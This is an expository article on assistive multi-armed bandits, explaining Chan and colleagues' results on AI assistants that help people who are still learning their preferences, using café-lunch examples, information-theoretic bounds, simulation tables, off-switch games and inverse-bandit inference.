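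The assistant in the café example keeps the person from having the lunches that would teach them about the new café. It also wrongly treats their later requests as evidence that the usual café is better for them. Suppose the person asks for the usual café on 48 of the next 50 days. If the assistant assumes the person is noisily optimal and errs 5% of the time, each of those requests multiplies the odds in favour of the usual café by 19, and each of the other two divides them by 19. Together, the 50 requests multiply the odds by $19^{46}$, a number with 59 digits. The correct factor is 1, because the person has never eaten at the new café and would have made the same requests whether its food was wonderful or awful.

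Either kind of damage is easier to undo when it occurs without the other. If the new café is shut for a month, the person can't learn about it, but an assistant that knows about the closure has no reason to conclude from their requests that they dislike it, and can order from there when it reopens. An observer that only records the person's choices may draw the wrong conclusion for a while, but the person can still try the new café and change their habits, and eventually the record changes too.

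Overriding a person's experiments can create a loop. If the assistant overrides their choice to try a new café, they learn nothing about it, and their later requests don't change. The assistant counts those requests as further evidence that they prefer their usual café, which makes it more certain to override the next experiment. In many recommendation systems, too, what people see affects the choices the system learns from.

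The person can break the loop by insisting, but the number of requests needed rises every day. After those 50 days the usual café leads by 58 requests to 2, so they would have to ask for the new one 56 days in a row before the assistant ordered from it. People usually make exploratory choices out of curiosity, and someone who is only curious probably won't persist that long, though someone who is sure of what they want might.

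Experiments are more likely to succeed when the assistant has no record yet. Someone who asks for four cafés once each, on four successive days, gets all four if ties go to the current request. If ties go to the earlier leader, they get the first café four times. The same plan can therefore work or fail because of a tie-breaking rule that a designer might never think about. Even when ties go to the current request, someone who asks for each café on two days running gets each new café only on the second day, because on the first day an earlier café still has more votes.

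The harm comes from assuming that the person isn't missing any experience, rather than from ignoring rare requests. The assistant in Proposition 2 also ignores rare requests, but its scheduled trials give the person the missing experience. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, assistants that assumed no experience was missing usually left learners worse off than no assistant. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan writes that hardly anyone in AI safety has built on the work, mainly because models of this type proved too hard to apply to large AI systems. By 2022 the standard method was to train a reward model on people's preferences and then use it to train the AI system, without explicitly accounting for people's uncertainty about what they prefer.

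## Why informative choices can matter more than good ones

An assistant that never sees the rewards can still make up for many of a learner's faults, for example by scheduling trials of options they neglect and ignoring their random mistakes. But it can't tell whether the person liked yesterday's lunch unless their later requests reflect it. Someone who chooses badly but whose choices reveal what they have experienced can therefore be easier to help than someone who chooses well but reveals less.

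### Decoding a simple habit

Someone who uses win-stay-lose-shift alone never settles on the better arm. Robbins worked out their long-run average reward for two arms that pay 1 point with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and otherwise pay nothing:

$$\frac{\alpha+\beta-2\alpha\beta}{2-(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The loss compared with always pulling the better arm peaks at about 0.17 points a round, when one arm never gives a reward and the other gives one about 59% of the time.

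Chan and colleagues show in Proposition 5 that, with the right assistant, the same person can do as well as the best possible bandit player when each pull either gives a reward or doesn't. The person requests the arm the assistant last executed if it gave a reward, and a different arm if it didn't. The assistant knows which arm it executed, so it can infer the reward from whether the person requests that arm again.

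In the example below, the assistant alternates between cafés A and B for six days, then orders from whichever has pleased the person more often.

| Day | Request | What the assistant infers | Order | Enjoyed? (hidden from the assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing yet | A | yes |
| 2 | A | A was good on day 1 | B | no |
| 3 | A | B was bad on day 2 | A | no |
| 4 | B | A was bad on day 3 | B | yes |
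| 5 | B | B was good on day 4 | A | yes |
| 6 | A | A was good on day 5 | B | no |
| 7 | A | B was bad on day 6 | A | no |
| 8 | B | A was bad on day 7 | A | yes |

By day 7 the assistant knows that the person enjoyed two of three lunches at A and one of three at B. The request for A on day 2 meant that A had been good, while the same request on day 3 meant that B had been bad. On day 8 the person asks for B, but only because of one disappointing lunch at A. The assistant orders from A anyway because A still has the better record, with two good lunches out of four.

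The assistant could use a better plan than six fixed trials. It recovers each reward before choosing the next arm, so it can run any bandit algorithm, including UCB or the optimal strategy for the problem. The pair can then do as well as a single player who sees every reward, which is the best any pair can do. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a trained assistant came close to this limit.

Overriding requests does no harm here, unlike in the case of the person who wanted to try a new café. Someone who uses win-stay-lose-shift remembers only the last round, so the assistant isn't interrupting learning that builds up over many rounds. The assistant keeps the records instead. The person gets good lunches but never learns which café is better, and if the assistant broke down, they would go back to switching cafés after each bad lunch.

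Enjoyment usually comes in degrees, but an assistant may not need precise reports of it. In *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication*, Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2021) found that a learner keeps the same guarantee on regret when each reward is compressed to as few as 3 bits, which a request for one of eight arms can carry. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (2025) cites results showing that a single bit can be enough for comparable regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A person could send such a bit by repeating a choice with a probability equal to their enjoyment. They would repeat a lunch worth 0.7 with a 70% chance, and over many lunches the share of repeats after each café would match their average enjoyment there.

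### Requests that are only signals

Chan and colleagues also describe a person who uses two arms as "yes" and "no" buttons, so that their requests have nothing to do with what they want. Whichever arm they have just experienced, they ask for the second arm if it gave a reward and the first if it didn't.

On their own, they could do worse than someone choosing at random. If the first arm gives a point 80% of the time and the second 40%, they average about 0.57 points a round, while random choice averages 0.6. But with an assistant that understands the signals, they can match the best bandit player, as can the person using win-stay-lose-shift.

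This strategy is attractive only because the assistant can note a request without carrying it out. Chan and colleagues also tried two arrangements in which the assistant observes only choices that are carried out. In one, the person and assistant take turns choosing. In the other, the assistant decides each round whether to act or let the person act. To report a bad lunch at the better café, the person would have to eat at the worse one, which loses them 0.2 points on average if the cafés please them 70% and 50% of the time. Pure signalling no longer makes sense in these versions, and win-stay-lose-shift becomes much less attractive.

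People can sometimes signal what they want without giving anything up, even when their choice is carried out. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives the example of a person and a robot building a shape from blocks, with one block left for each to place. One possible target needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the second shape can start with either block. If they always start with the top one, they can still get their shape, and a block at the side then unambiguously means the first shape. If the person wants the first shape and places a block at the side, a robot that doesn't expect signals will still assume the second if it began more than two-thirds sure of it, and the person has no move that would correct it. However, the person in this example knows the target from the start, unlike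 someone who is still learning what they want.

### How much the requests have to reveal

Any successful pair needs informative requests, whatever strategy the person uses. Proposition 6 puts a number on this using mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) Suppose each of $N$ arms is equally likely to be the best. If the assistant executes a wrong arm in some round with probability at most $f$, the requests up to that round must carry at least

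$$(1-f)\log_2 N-1$$

bits about which arm is best.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain as a matter of asking questions:

1. Before the first request, it would take $\log_2 N$ bits to identify the best arm.
2. Now suppose an observer knows which arm the assistant has picked. They can first ask whether it is the best one, and the answer is worth at most 1 bit.
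3. If the pick is wrong, which happens with probability at most $f$, the observer still has to find the best of the other arms. That takes at most $\log_2 N$ bits. On average, then, at most $1+f\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty remain after the pick.
4. The pick has therefore supplied at least $\log_2 N-1-f\log_2 N$ bits, which is the bound.
5. The assistant learns about the best arm only from the requests, so they must contain at least as much information as its pick. This step is called the data processing inequality: no way of processing data can add information to it.

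If the assistant makes some of its choices at random, it also needs the record of those choices to interpret the requests. The bound then applies to both records together.

With four arms and an error rate of 10%, the requests must carry at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits of the 2 bits that would identify the best arm. With two arms the formula gives −0.1, which is no constraint. This happens because the second step allows a full bit for a question whose answer is "yes" nine times in ten, when that answer carries only 0.47 bits. Scarlett and Cevher advise using the exact version of the inequality when there are two options. It requires about 0.53 bits for two arms and about 1.37 for four.

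Corollary 7 applies the same minimum to the information that the requests contain about the person's experience (the arms the assistant has executed and the resulting rewards). A learner starts out knowing nothing about which arm is best, so their requests can't contain more information about it than their experience does.

Suppose the person enjoys lunch at one café 80% of the time and at another 40% of the time, but nobody knows which is which. One lunch provides at most about an eighth of a bit about which is better. To pick the better café nine times in ten, an assistant needs 0.53 bits, so the person has to eat at least five lunches first, even if they report every one perfectly. Five is only a lower bound and is too few, but nine lunches at the same café are enough.

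The assistant therefore has to make sure the person tries the arms, or the person will have nothing to communicate. Chan and colleagues point out that an assistant can't achieve logarithmic regret just by executing whichever arm currently looks best. Even if it interpreted the person's signals very well, it could fail because it would stop giving them experiences worth reporting.

### Information and regret in simulation

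Chan and colleagues tested whether this kind of information predicts how much an assistant can achieve. They simulated a person following each of about a dozen strategies on problems with four arms and 50 rounds, and trained an assistant for each strategy. They compared the pair's regret with the mutual information between the best arm and the person's requests in the first five rounds. The correlation was −0.82, so pairs tended to have lower regret when the person's requests were more informative.

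Several of these strategies were versions of epsilon-greedy with less random choice, or of Thompson sampling in which the person averages several draws for each arm before choosing. The more deterministic versions tended to be easier to help. Some randomness is useful when a person plays alone. Of the epsilon-greedy settings that Chan and colleagues tried without an assistant, ε = 0.1, which makes one choice in ten random, worked best. But an assistant can arrange the experiments itself, and then the person's random choices mostly make their requests harder to interpret.

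The two strategies with the most informative requests were win-stay-lose-shift and the Gittins index. Win-stay-lose-shift never settles on the best arm when used alone, while the Gittins index is close to optimal, so bad choices aren't helpful in themselves. Both strategies make requests that depend closely on what the person has experienced. The correlation is good support for the theory in simulation, but many of the strategies were closely related, so the dozen data points are not fully independent evidence.

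Outside bandits, too, behavior can be more informative when it is less rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so their driving revealed almost nothing about them. Those who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. Their driving revealed about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify their preferences. These inferences used the correct model of the driver's short-sightedness, but treating biased people as noisily optimal could be worse than making no inference at all.

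### What this would ask of real people

Chan later called Proposition 5 "pretty obvious", although the original paper had presented it as surprising. It probably is obvious that people can help a partner by keeping it informed. But the assistant must also know how the person's choices reflect what they have learned, which is a harder requirement. Suppose someone who had lunch at B yesterday asks for A today. They may be reporting that B was bad, think A is better overall, or just be curious about A. An assistant that expects the wrong strategy will draw the wrong conclusion. In the simulations, the assistant trained for win-stay-lose-shift raised the score of a person who used that strategy by 3.75 points over 50 rounds, but lowered an epsilon-greedy person's score by 0.60 points.

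Real people don't follow win-stay-lose-shift very closely. In *Anterior insular cortex glutamate-glutamine (Glx) levels predict general psychopathology*, 52 people played two-armed bandits. When playing for gains, they repeated their choice after 84.5% of wins, but also after 79.3% of losses. Suppose someone repeated their café requests at these rates, considering only the last lunch. They would repeat after about 82.9% of lunches at a café they enjoy 70% of the time, and after 81.9% at one they enjoy half the time. An assistant that relied only on these repeats would need roughly 4,500 lunches at each café to pick the better one nine times in ten, compared with about 19 if the person followed win-stay-lose-shift strictly.

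This calculation makes people look less informative than they are. Someone who returns after a bad lunch may be sensibly relying on ten good ones before it, in which case their request contains information about all of them. But the assistant would need a different model to extract that information.

Even people who are trying to be informative are hard to interpret. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) used data from 60 people who moved through a grid in which each color of tile was either safe or carried a penalty. Some of them knew that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's score would add to their pay. A robot that treated these routes as deliberate teaching worked out the safe colors no better than one that assumed people were just taking good routes. One reason was that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were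 supposed to be teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that looks for signals responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. However, their test was a calculated block-building example without human participants.

People do adapt to machines when they think it will pay off. In an experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants changed their choices according to how they thought a recommender system learned, and nearly half said they did this on the platforms they normally use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training and interface design could also bring people's stated preferences closer to the model an algorithm assumes. But training that required people to calculate regret didn't carry over to a new task, probably because the calculation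 was too demanding.

Win-stay-lose-shift is much easier to follow than that, since people only have to remember one outcome, but it would still feel strange. After one bad lunch at a favorite café, the person would have to ask for somewhere else and trust the assistant not to take the request literally. They would also have no way to say that they just wanted to try the other place.

If the assistant can observe rewards directly, people don't need to encode them in their choices. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) makes this change to the model so that a robot can correct for people's excessive caution about risk. In the café example, a button for "I enjoyed that" would give the assistant the same information as win-stay-lose-shift, and the person could go back to using requests just to ask for lunch.

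## When to act, when to watch and when to follow

When a person asks for lunch from a café they have never tried, the assistant has to weigh what the person might learn against the risk of a worse lunch. Which matters more depends mostly on how many lunches are still to come.

### What one experiment is worth

Suppose the person enjoys 60% of lunches at their usual café. Neither they nor the assistant knows anything about the new one, so both treat every rate of enjoyable lunches from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An enjoyed lunch is worth 1 point, and $T$ lunches remain, including today's. After one lunch at the new café, the person will commit to it if they enjoyed the lunch and otherwise return to the usual one for good.

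1. Today's lunch has an expected value of 0.5 at the new café and 0.6 at the usual one, so the trial costs 0.1 points.
2. The person enjoys the trial lunch with probability 1/2. Their estimate for the new café then rises to 2/3, which is 1/15 above the usual café's rate, and they expect to gain that much at each of the remaining $T-1$ lunches.
3. If they don't enjoy it, they go back to the usual café and lose nothing more.

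The expected net gain is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{15}\,(T-1)-\frac{1}{10}=\frac{T-1}{30}-\frac{1}{10}.$$

The trial is worthwhile only if more than four lunches remain in total. With five left it gains 0.03 points, and with fifty it gains 1.53. A person who stays ready to switch back after a later bad lunch does slightly better, and the trial is worthwhile for them even with four left.

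The assistant usually can't tell whether an odd request is an experiment or a slip. Suppose that if it is a slip, the person already knows they enjoy half of their lunches at the other café, so granting the request loses them 0.1 points and they learn nothing. If an experiment has probability $q$, the assistant should grant the request when $q(T-1)/30 > 0.1$, which means $q > 3/(T-1)$. With fifty lunches left, a 7% chance that the person is experimenting is enough. With ten left, the chance has to be more than one in three. Treating rare requests as mistakes may therefore be right in the last week of an office job but a serious error in the first.

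A greedy person would never make this request, because they expect to enjoy only half of the new café's lunches. The trial is worth just as much to them, but the assistant would have to order it without being asked.

### Deferring to people who know and people who don't

In a better-known model of when a machine should leave a decision to a person, deferring is always safe if the person is rational. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering some action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The person knows $U$, the value of the action to them compared with doing nothing, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. The advantage of deferring over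 the robot's next best option is then

$$\Delta=\min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\bigr\}.$$

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse than switching off or acting at once, however confident the robot is.

In the café example, the action is ordering from the new café instead of the usual one, and $U$ is the new café's rate minus 0.6. If the person knows the rate, the first term is 0.08 and the second is 0.18, so deferring is worth 0.08 points a lunch. If they have never eaten there, they know no more than the assistant, so they will always say no and asking them is worth nothing. After one lunch they will say yes if they enjoyed it, and asking is worth 1/30 of a point, or about 0.033. The gain from granting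 the first request comes entirely from this increase, which applies at each of the $T-1$ later lunches.

Deferring to someone who knows nothing about the new café does no harm on a single day, but over fifty lunches it loses the 1.53 points that a trial would have gained. The person keeps declining and so never learns what the café is like.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for people who choose badly. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief the robot might hold and to people who err with any probability. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot estimates $U$ from the person's choices between pairs of options, such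 as risottos with different amounts of butter. But in all three versions, the person knows what they like and at worst fails to act on it. A learner's errors also depend on what the assistant has let them try, so the assistant can reduce those errors.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) changes what each side knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues prove that if both sides are rational and one knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone without any loss. Otherwise, the best plan may be for the assistant to act alone in some cases and ask in others. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system they have, while the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The expected payoff is 1 point if the assistant always asks first, but 1.75 if it runs code for the old version at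 once and asks only about code for the new one.

In the assistive bandit, the person knows at least as much about the arms as the assistant does, so the assistant could follow every request if the person also planned perfectly. Most learners don't plan perfectly, so the assistant has a reason to intervene.

### Training an assistant in simulation

Chan and colleagues used simulations to find out how an assistant should combine its own choices with the person's. Each game had four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave 1 point with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing, and these probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of every game. The best of the four arms gives 0.8 points a round on average, so a player who chose at random would score about 15 points less per game than one who always chose the best arm.

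The assistant was a recurrent neural network. In each round it took in the last arm executed and the person's new request, and it output a probability for each of the four arms. Chan and colleagues trained it with a policy gradient method. The network plays a batch of games, the algorithm raises the probability of the choices that led to better totals, and the process repeats. They ran 100 batches of 5,000 games for each model of the person.

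They used six models. The first four were the epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1, win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index. The fifth was the upper-credible-limit learner (UCL), a noisy algorithm similar to UCB that other researchers have used to model human choices. The sixth was a noisily optimal person who picks at random in one round out of ten.

With an assistant trained on the right model, all four imperfect learners did better than they would have alone. The person using win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5 points with help, compared with 3.2 for the best unaided strategy. Help was worth 3.75 points to this person, so their regret alone would have been about 7. The epsilon-greedy person gained 2.13 points with an assistant that modelled them correctly but lost 3.95 with one that treated them as noisily optimal.

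The person following the Gittins index lost 0.71 points even with an assistant trained for them. A perfect assistant could have avoided this loss by copying every request, so it comes from imperfect training. Differences of a few tenths of a point in these results are therefore weak evidence about which kind of help is best.

### Explore, watch, exploit

In the version of the model where the assistant moves first, it learns about the person's preferences only in the rounds when it lets them choose. Chan and colleagues found that the trained assistant divided such a game into three phases. At first it chose the arms about equally often, so that the person could learn about them. Then it let the person choose and watched what they picked. For the remaining rounds it chose the arm it had inferred to be best. The best plan for Hadfield-Menell's coffee-or-tea robot follows the same order.

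A case with two cafés shows how long the exploring phase should be. The person enjoys 80% of lunches at one café and 40% at the other, and neither they nor the assistant knows which is which. Fifty lunches remain. The assistant orders $k$ lunches from each café, lets the person choose once, and then copies that choice for the rest of the time. The person is greedy, so they choose the café where they enjoyed more lunches, breaking ties at random. If $e_k$ is the probability that they choose the worse café, the expected loss is

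$$0.4\,k+0.4\,e_k\,(50-2k).$$

The first term is the cost of exploring and the second is the cost of settling on the wrong café.

| Lunches at each café before watching | Chance that the person chooses the worse café | Expected loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 30% | 6.2 |
| 3 | 16% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 9% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3% | 4.4 |

Exploring works best with five lunches at each café. An assistant that skips exploring copies a guess, and one that explores twice as long loses more from bad lunches than it gains by avoiding mistakes.

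If the person already knows which café is better, exploring only wastes lunches. Someone who knows but slips one time in ten loses 0.04 points on average for each lunch they choose themselves. Watching five choices therefore loses 0.2 points, and the café they choose most often will be the better one 99% of the time. In the simulations, too, an assistant trained to help a noisily optimal person skipped the exploring phase. It watched and then exploited, which is the wrong sequence with a learner, whose first few choices are mostly guesses.

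The assistant's task is harder when it and the person take turns, because it has to choose in the early rounds, when it knows almost nothing, and can't stop the person from choosing at random late in the game, when both could already be choosing the best arm. Assistance still reduced regret for the epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and UCL learners, both in this version and in the one where the assistant moves first. Assistants that ignored the person's learning did worse than no assistant in almost every case.

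### What happens when the model of the person is wrong

Nobody knows which rule a real person follows, so Chan and colleagues also paired each trained assistant with every kind of person. The table shows how many points each assistant added or lost over 50 rounds, compared with the person playing alone. Each row is one assistant, and the last column is its average across the five learners, excluding the noisily optimal person.

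| Assistant trained for | Epsilon-greedy person | Win-stay-lose-shift person | Thompson sampling person | UCL person | Gittins index person | Noisily optimal person | Average of the five learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| Thompson sampling | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
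| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 | −0.02 |
| Gittins index | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 | −0.76 |
| Noisily optimal | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 | −1.27 |

The assistant that assumed a noisily optimal person, and so ignored the person's learning, harmed four of the five learners and had the worst average. The fifth, the UCL learner, gained 1.28 points. This learner explores deliberately but also makes many noisy choices, so an assistant that discounts unusual requests may remove more noise than learning.

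In 16 of the 20 cases where an assistant was trained for one kind of learner and paired with another, it still did better than an assistant that ignored learning. Three of the four exceptions involved the assistant trained for the Gittins index. Chan and colleagues write that it hurt performance "across the board", although it helped the UCL learner by 0.74 points. People who follow the Gittins index make almost no random choices, so this assistant probably learned to draw firm conclusions from single requests. With a noisier person, many of those conclusions would be wrong. Even the noisily optimal person did 3.09 points worse with this assistant.

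Training an assistant on the right model of the person didn't always give the best result. The person using Thompson sampling did slightly better with the assistant trained for win-stay-lose-shift, and the UCL learner did slightly better with the one trained for Thompson sampling. A perfectly trained assistant would do at least as well as any other with the person it was trained for, so these small reversals are another sign that training was imperfect.

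The assistant trained for epsilon-greedy looks like the safest choice for a designer who has to pick one without knowing how people learn. It helped every learner except the one following the Gittins index, who needed no help, and it was the only assistant that helped the epsilon-greedy learner. But these averages count all five learners equally, and real people may resemble one of them much more than the others, or none of them.

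### Correcting for excessive caution

All of these simulated people judge the rewards they receive accurately, even if they choose badly afterwards. Koller and colleagues simulated a person who misjudges rewards, following cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh risks. The person feels losses more strongly than gains, gives too much weight to small probabilities, and is less sensitive to differences between large amounts. The felt value of a gain is its square root, so a certain 25 points feels like 5, while an even chance of 64 points or nothing feels like 4 on average, even before any misjudgment of the probabilities. The person would take the 25 points, although the gamble is worth 32 on average.

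An assistant that learned only from this person's choices would copy their caution. Koller and colleagues therefore let the assistant see which class of reward each arm produced, but not how much the person valued it, much as a waiter might see that a diner got the fish without knowing how much they like it. The assistant works out how often each arm has produced each class and how those frequencies would appear to the person. It then looks for the values that best explain the person's past choices, removes the bias from them, and chooses the arm with the highest corrected average.

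Koller and colleagues tested this on two problems with two arms each, playing 300 games of 300 rounds. When the riskier arm was better, an unbiased UCB player averaged 100.4 points, the cautious person alone 82.0, and the person with the assistant 84.1. The assistant closed only about a ninth of the gap, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, the cautious person alone outscored the unbiased player, 161.4 to 155.9. The assistant lowered the person's score to 159.2, a statistically significant drop.

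These are modest results for an assistant that had been given the exact parameters of the person's bias. They also show that an assistant can make someone more rational but worse off, as in the second problem, where the person's caution happened to help. A real person who turns down the gamble may be misjudging it or may simply dislike uncertainty, and the assistant has something to correct only in the first case.

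### Is the model too simple?

Looking back in 2026, Chan thought the assistive bandit setting may be too simple to be interesting. The paper contained no human data, and Chan thought even a toy application with real people would have made it much stronger. It also didn't show how to build the idea into a practical algorithm, because the network just learned by trial and error to help simulated people whose rules the researchers had written. Chan had first worked on a more general model, with environments that change as people act in them, and felt that restricting it to bandits had removed much of what made it interesting.

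The criticism affects some results more than others. One simple example, realistic or not, is enough to prove that ignoring learning can trap a person on the wrong arm forever. But the sizes of the gains and losses in simulation depend on the five learning rules, the 50-round limit and the even spread of the arms' averages, so nobody should expect a real assistant to gain or lose the same amounts. The order of the three phases probably applies more widely, because people can't report on options they haven't tried.

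The theory of assistance games has advanced since 2019, but mostly for people who know what they want. The 2026 algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change from round to round, but the person must see each new preference before acting, and the sequence must be fixed before the interaction starts. They prove basic limits on what an assistant can learn if later preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make some assistance games much easier to solve by finding cases where a single action can reveal the person's goal, but this also requires the person to have a goal.

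Other researchers have modelled the person's learning explicitly, usually in tasks where the goal is clear. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, studied people steering an unfamiliar robot from a distance. The person learns how the robot responds by trying commands, and the robot plans its behavior to help them learn faster.

A result that closely resembles the three phases comes from Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*. In their model, an AI system recommends medical tests to a doctor who is still learning how much each result matters. The doctor learns only about the tests they see, but also makes guesses about the results of the others. Guan and colleagues prove that the best policy eventually settles on a fixed set of tests, and that it may first need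 to vary them for the doctor's benefit. In the simplest case, with two equally important tests and only one allowed per patient, the AI system should alternate between them if their correlation is greater than

$$\rho^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta/\alpha^2}}.$$

$\delta$ is the weight of the next patient relative to the current one, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the doctor's error about a test shrinks each time they see it. If the error halves each time, the threshold is about 0.12 when $\delta$ is 0.99 and about 0.76 when $\delta$ is 0.5. As in the café calculation, teaching is worth more when the future matters more. The AI system doesn't need a watching phase, however, because the importance of each test is already available to it. An assistant helping someone discover their tastes has to get that information from the person.

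Guan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar idea with 33 people learning to race drones in a simulator. Their AI coach blends an expert's commands with the learner's and decides from moment to moment how much to take over. They trained it with the same algorithm Chan and colleagues used, on simulated learners whose skill could change after each success or failure. The coach's reward was the improvement in the learner's skill, so it got no reward for flying well on the learner's behalf.

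Wang and colleagues also varied how the simulated learners responded to success and failure from one training episode to the next. This is a practical way to address the problem of wrong models, because the coach has to work with many kinds of learner. After about 40 minutes of practice, people trained by this coach cut their lap times by 27.9% on average and had 3.5 fewer failures per lap. People trained by a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule cut their lap times by 11.3% and had 2 fewer failures per lap. With an assistant that stepped in only to prevent mistakes, the improvements were 6.2% and 1.1 failures. People trained by the new coach improved the most on both measures, but with 11 people in each group, the differences between the coaches weren't statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.16).

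Designers so far have no standard way to decide when a system should act and when it should step back. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI systems, counts nine works in which the system learns when and how to intervene and six that use fixed rules or thresholds. The rest allow only one kind of intervention. Rules are easier to inspect but fail when conditions change. Learned policies adapt to each person, but someone has to decide what the system may do to whom and how confident it must be before acting.

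The drone coach could estimate a learner's skill from the time they took to fly between gates, and the researchers could check the result with a stopwatch. An assistant that helps people discover their tastes has no such measure of whether someone has come to like a café, so it has to rely on what they choose or say.

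## Inferring preferences from a record of exploration

An observer may be able to work out what someone likes from their choices, even without seeing how much they enjoyed each one. The record might show that a person alternated between two cafés for three weeks, then went mostly to the first, and hasn't been back to the second since June. Chan and colleagues use the name "inverse bandit" for the problem of working out each option's average reward from the sequence of choices alone. In this problem, the observer never changes what the person gets.

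In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers and asked whether an observer could find out what an agent wants "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Most later methods assumed an expert who had finished learning.

### What five choices reveal

Chan and colleagues tested what happens when an observer makes that assumption about someone who is still learning. Simulated learners made five choices in the same four-arm game from their assistants' training. The observer first treated all combinations of the arms' reward probabilities as equally likely, then updated on the five choices, once using the learner's actual rule and once assuming a noisily optimal person. The scores below are the logarithm of the observer's final density at the true probabilities. The prior scores 0, so an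 observer with a negative score would have done better to ignore the choices.

| Learner | Score with the correct rule | Score assuming a noisily optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

For the epsilon-greedy learner, the correct rule raised the density at the truth by a factor of about 1.6, and the wrong assumption lowered it by about a fifth. The wrong assumption also left the observer worse off than its prior with the Thompson sampling and UCL learners. The observer learned almost nothing from those two even with the correct rule, because their first five choices are mostly guesses and noise, so the benefit of knowing the rule was avoiding false conclusions.

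The observer scored 1.55 when the person really was noisily optimal, so over five choices, preferences are easiest to infer from someone who already knows what they want. But a long record of a learner's choices can reveal information that an expert's choices can't.

### How giving up on an option reveals its value

Someone who has settled on a café shows only which one they prefer. If they eat at A every day, they might enjoy B almost as much or hardly at all, and another year of lunches at A won't help an observer decide which. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) show in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that an observer can estimate how much worse the other options are from the period before the person settles. A careful learner drops a terrible option quickly but needs many trials to be sure that a slightly worse one is worse, so the time they take to give up on an option indicates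 how much worse it is.

The simplest case is a learner who tries all remaining arms equally often and drops an arm once its average is clearly below the leader's. If the learner plans to play $T$ rounds and has tried each remaining arm $n$ times, "clearly" means a difference of at least

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

The difference between the two averages is below this threshold before the last trial and above it afterward, when the learner drops an arm, so it must then be very close to the threshold. The observer can't see the averages, but it can estimate their difference by counting the trials and calculating the threshold.

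Suppose the learner plans 10,000 lunches and drops café B after 460 lunches at each café. The threshold is then 0.40, so the observer infers that the learner enjoyed B about 40 percentage points less often than A. If the learner had dropped B after 205 lunches at each, the observer would have inferred a gap of about 60 points. The 40-point estimate would typically be off by about 3 points, which is as accurate as the learner's own estimate from those lunches.

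A UCB learner never drops an arm for good, but a similar calculation works. The observer finds the last time the learner tried the worse arm before returning to the leader. At that point, average plus bonus was almost equal for the two arms, so their averages must have differed by about as much as their bonuses. If B had 94 trials by then and A had 9,000, and the bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$, the bonuses are about 0.44 and 0.05. The observer again infers a gap of about 0.40.

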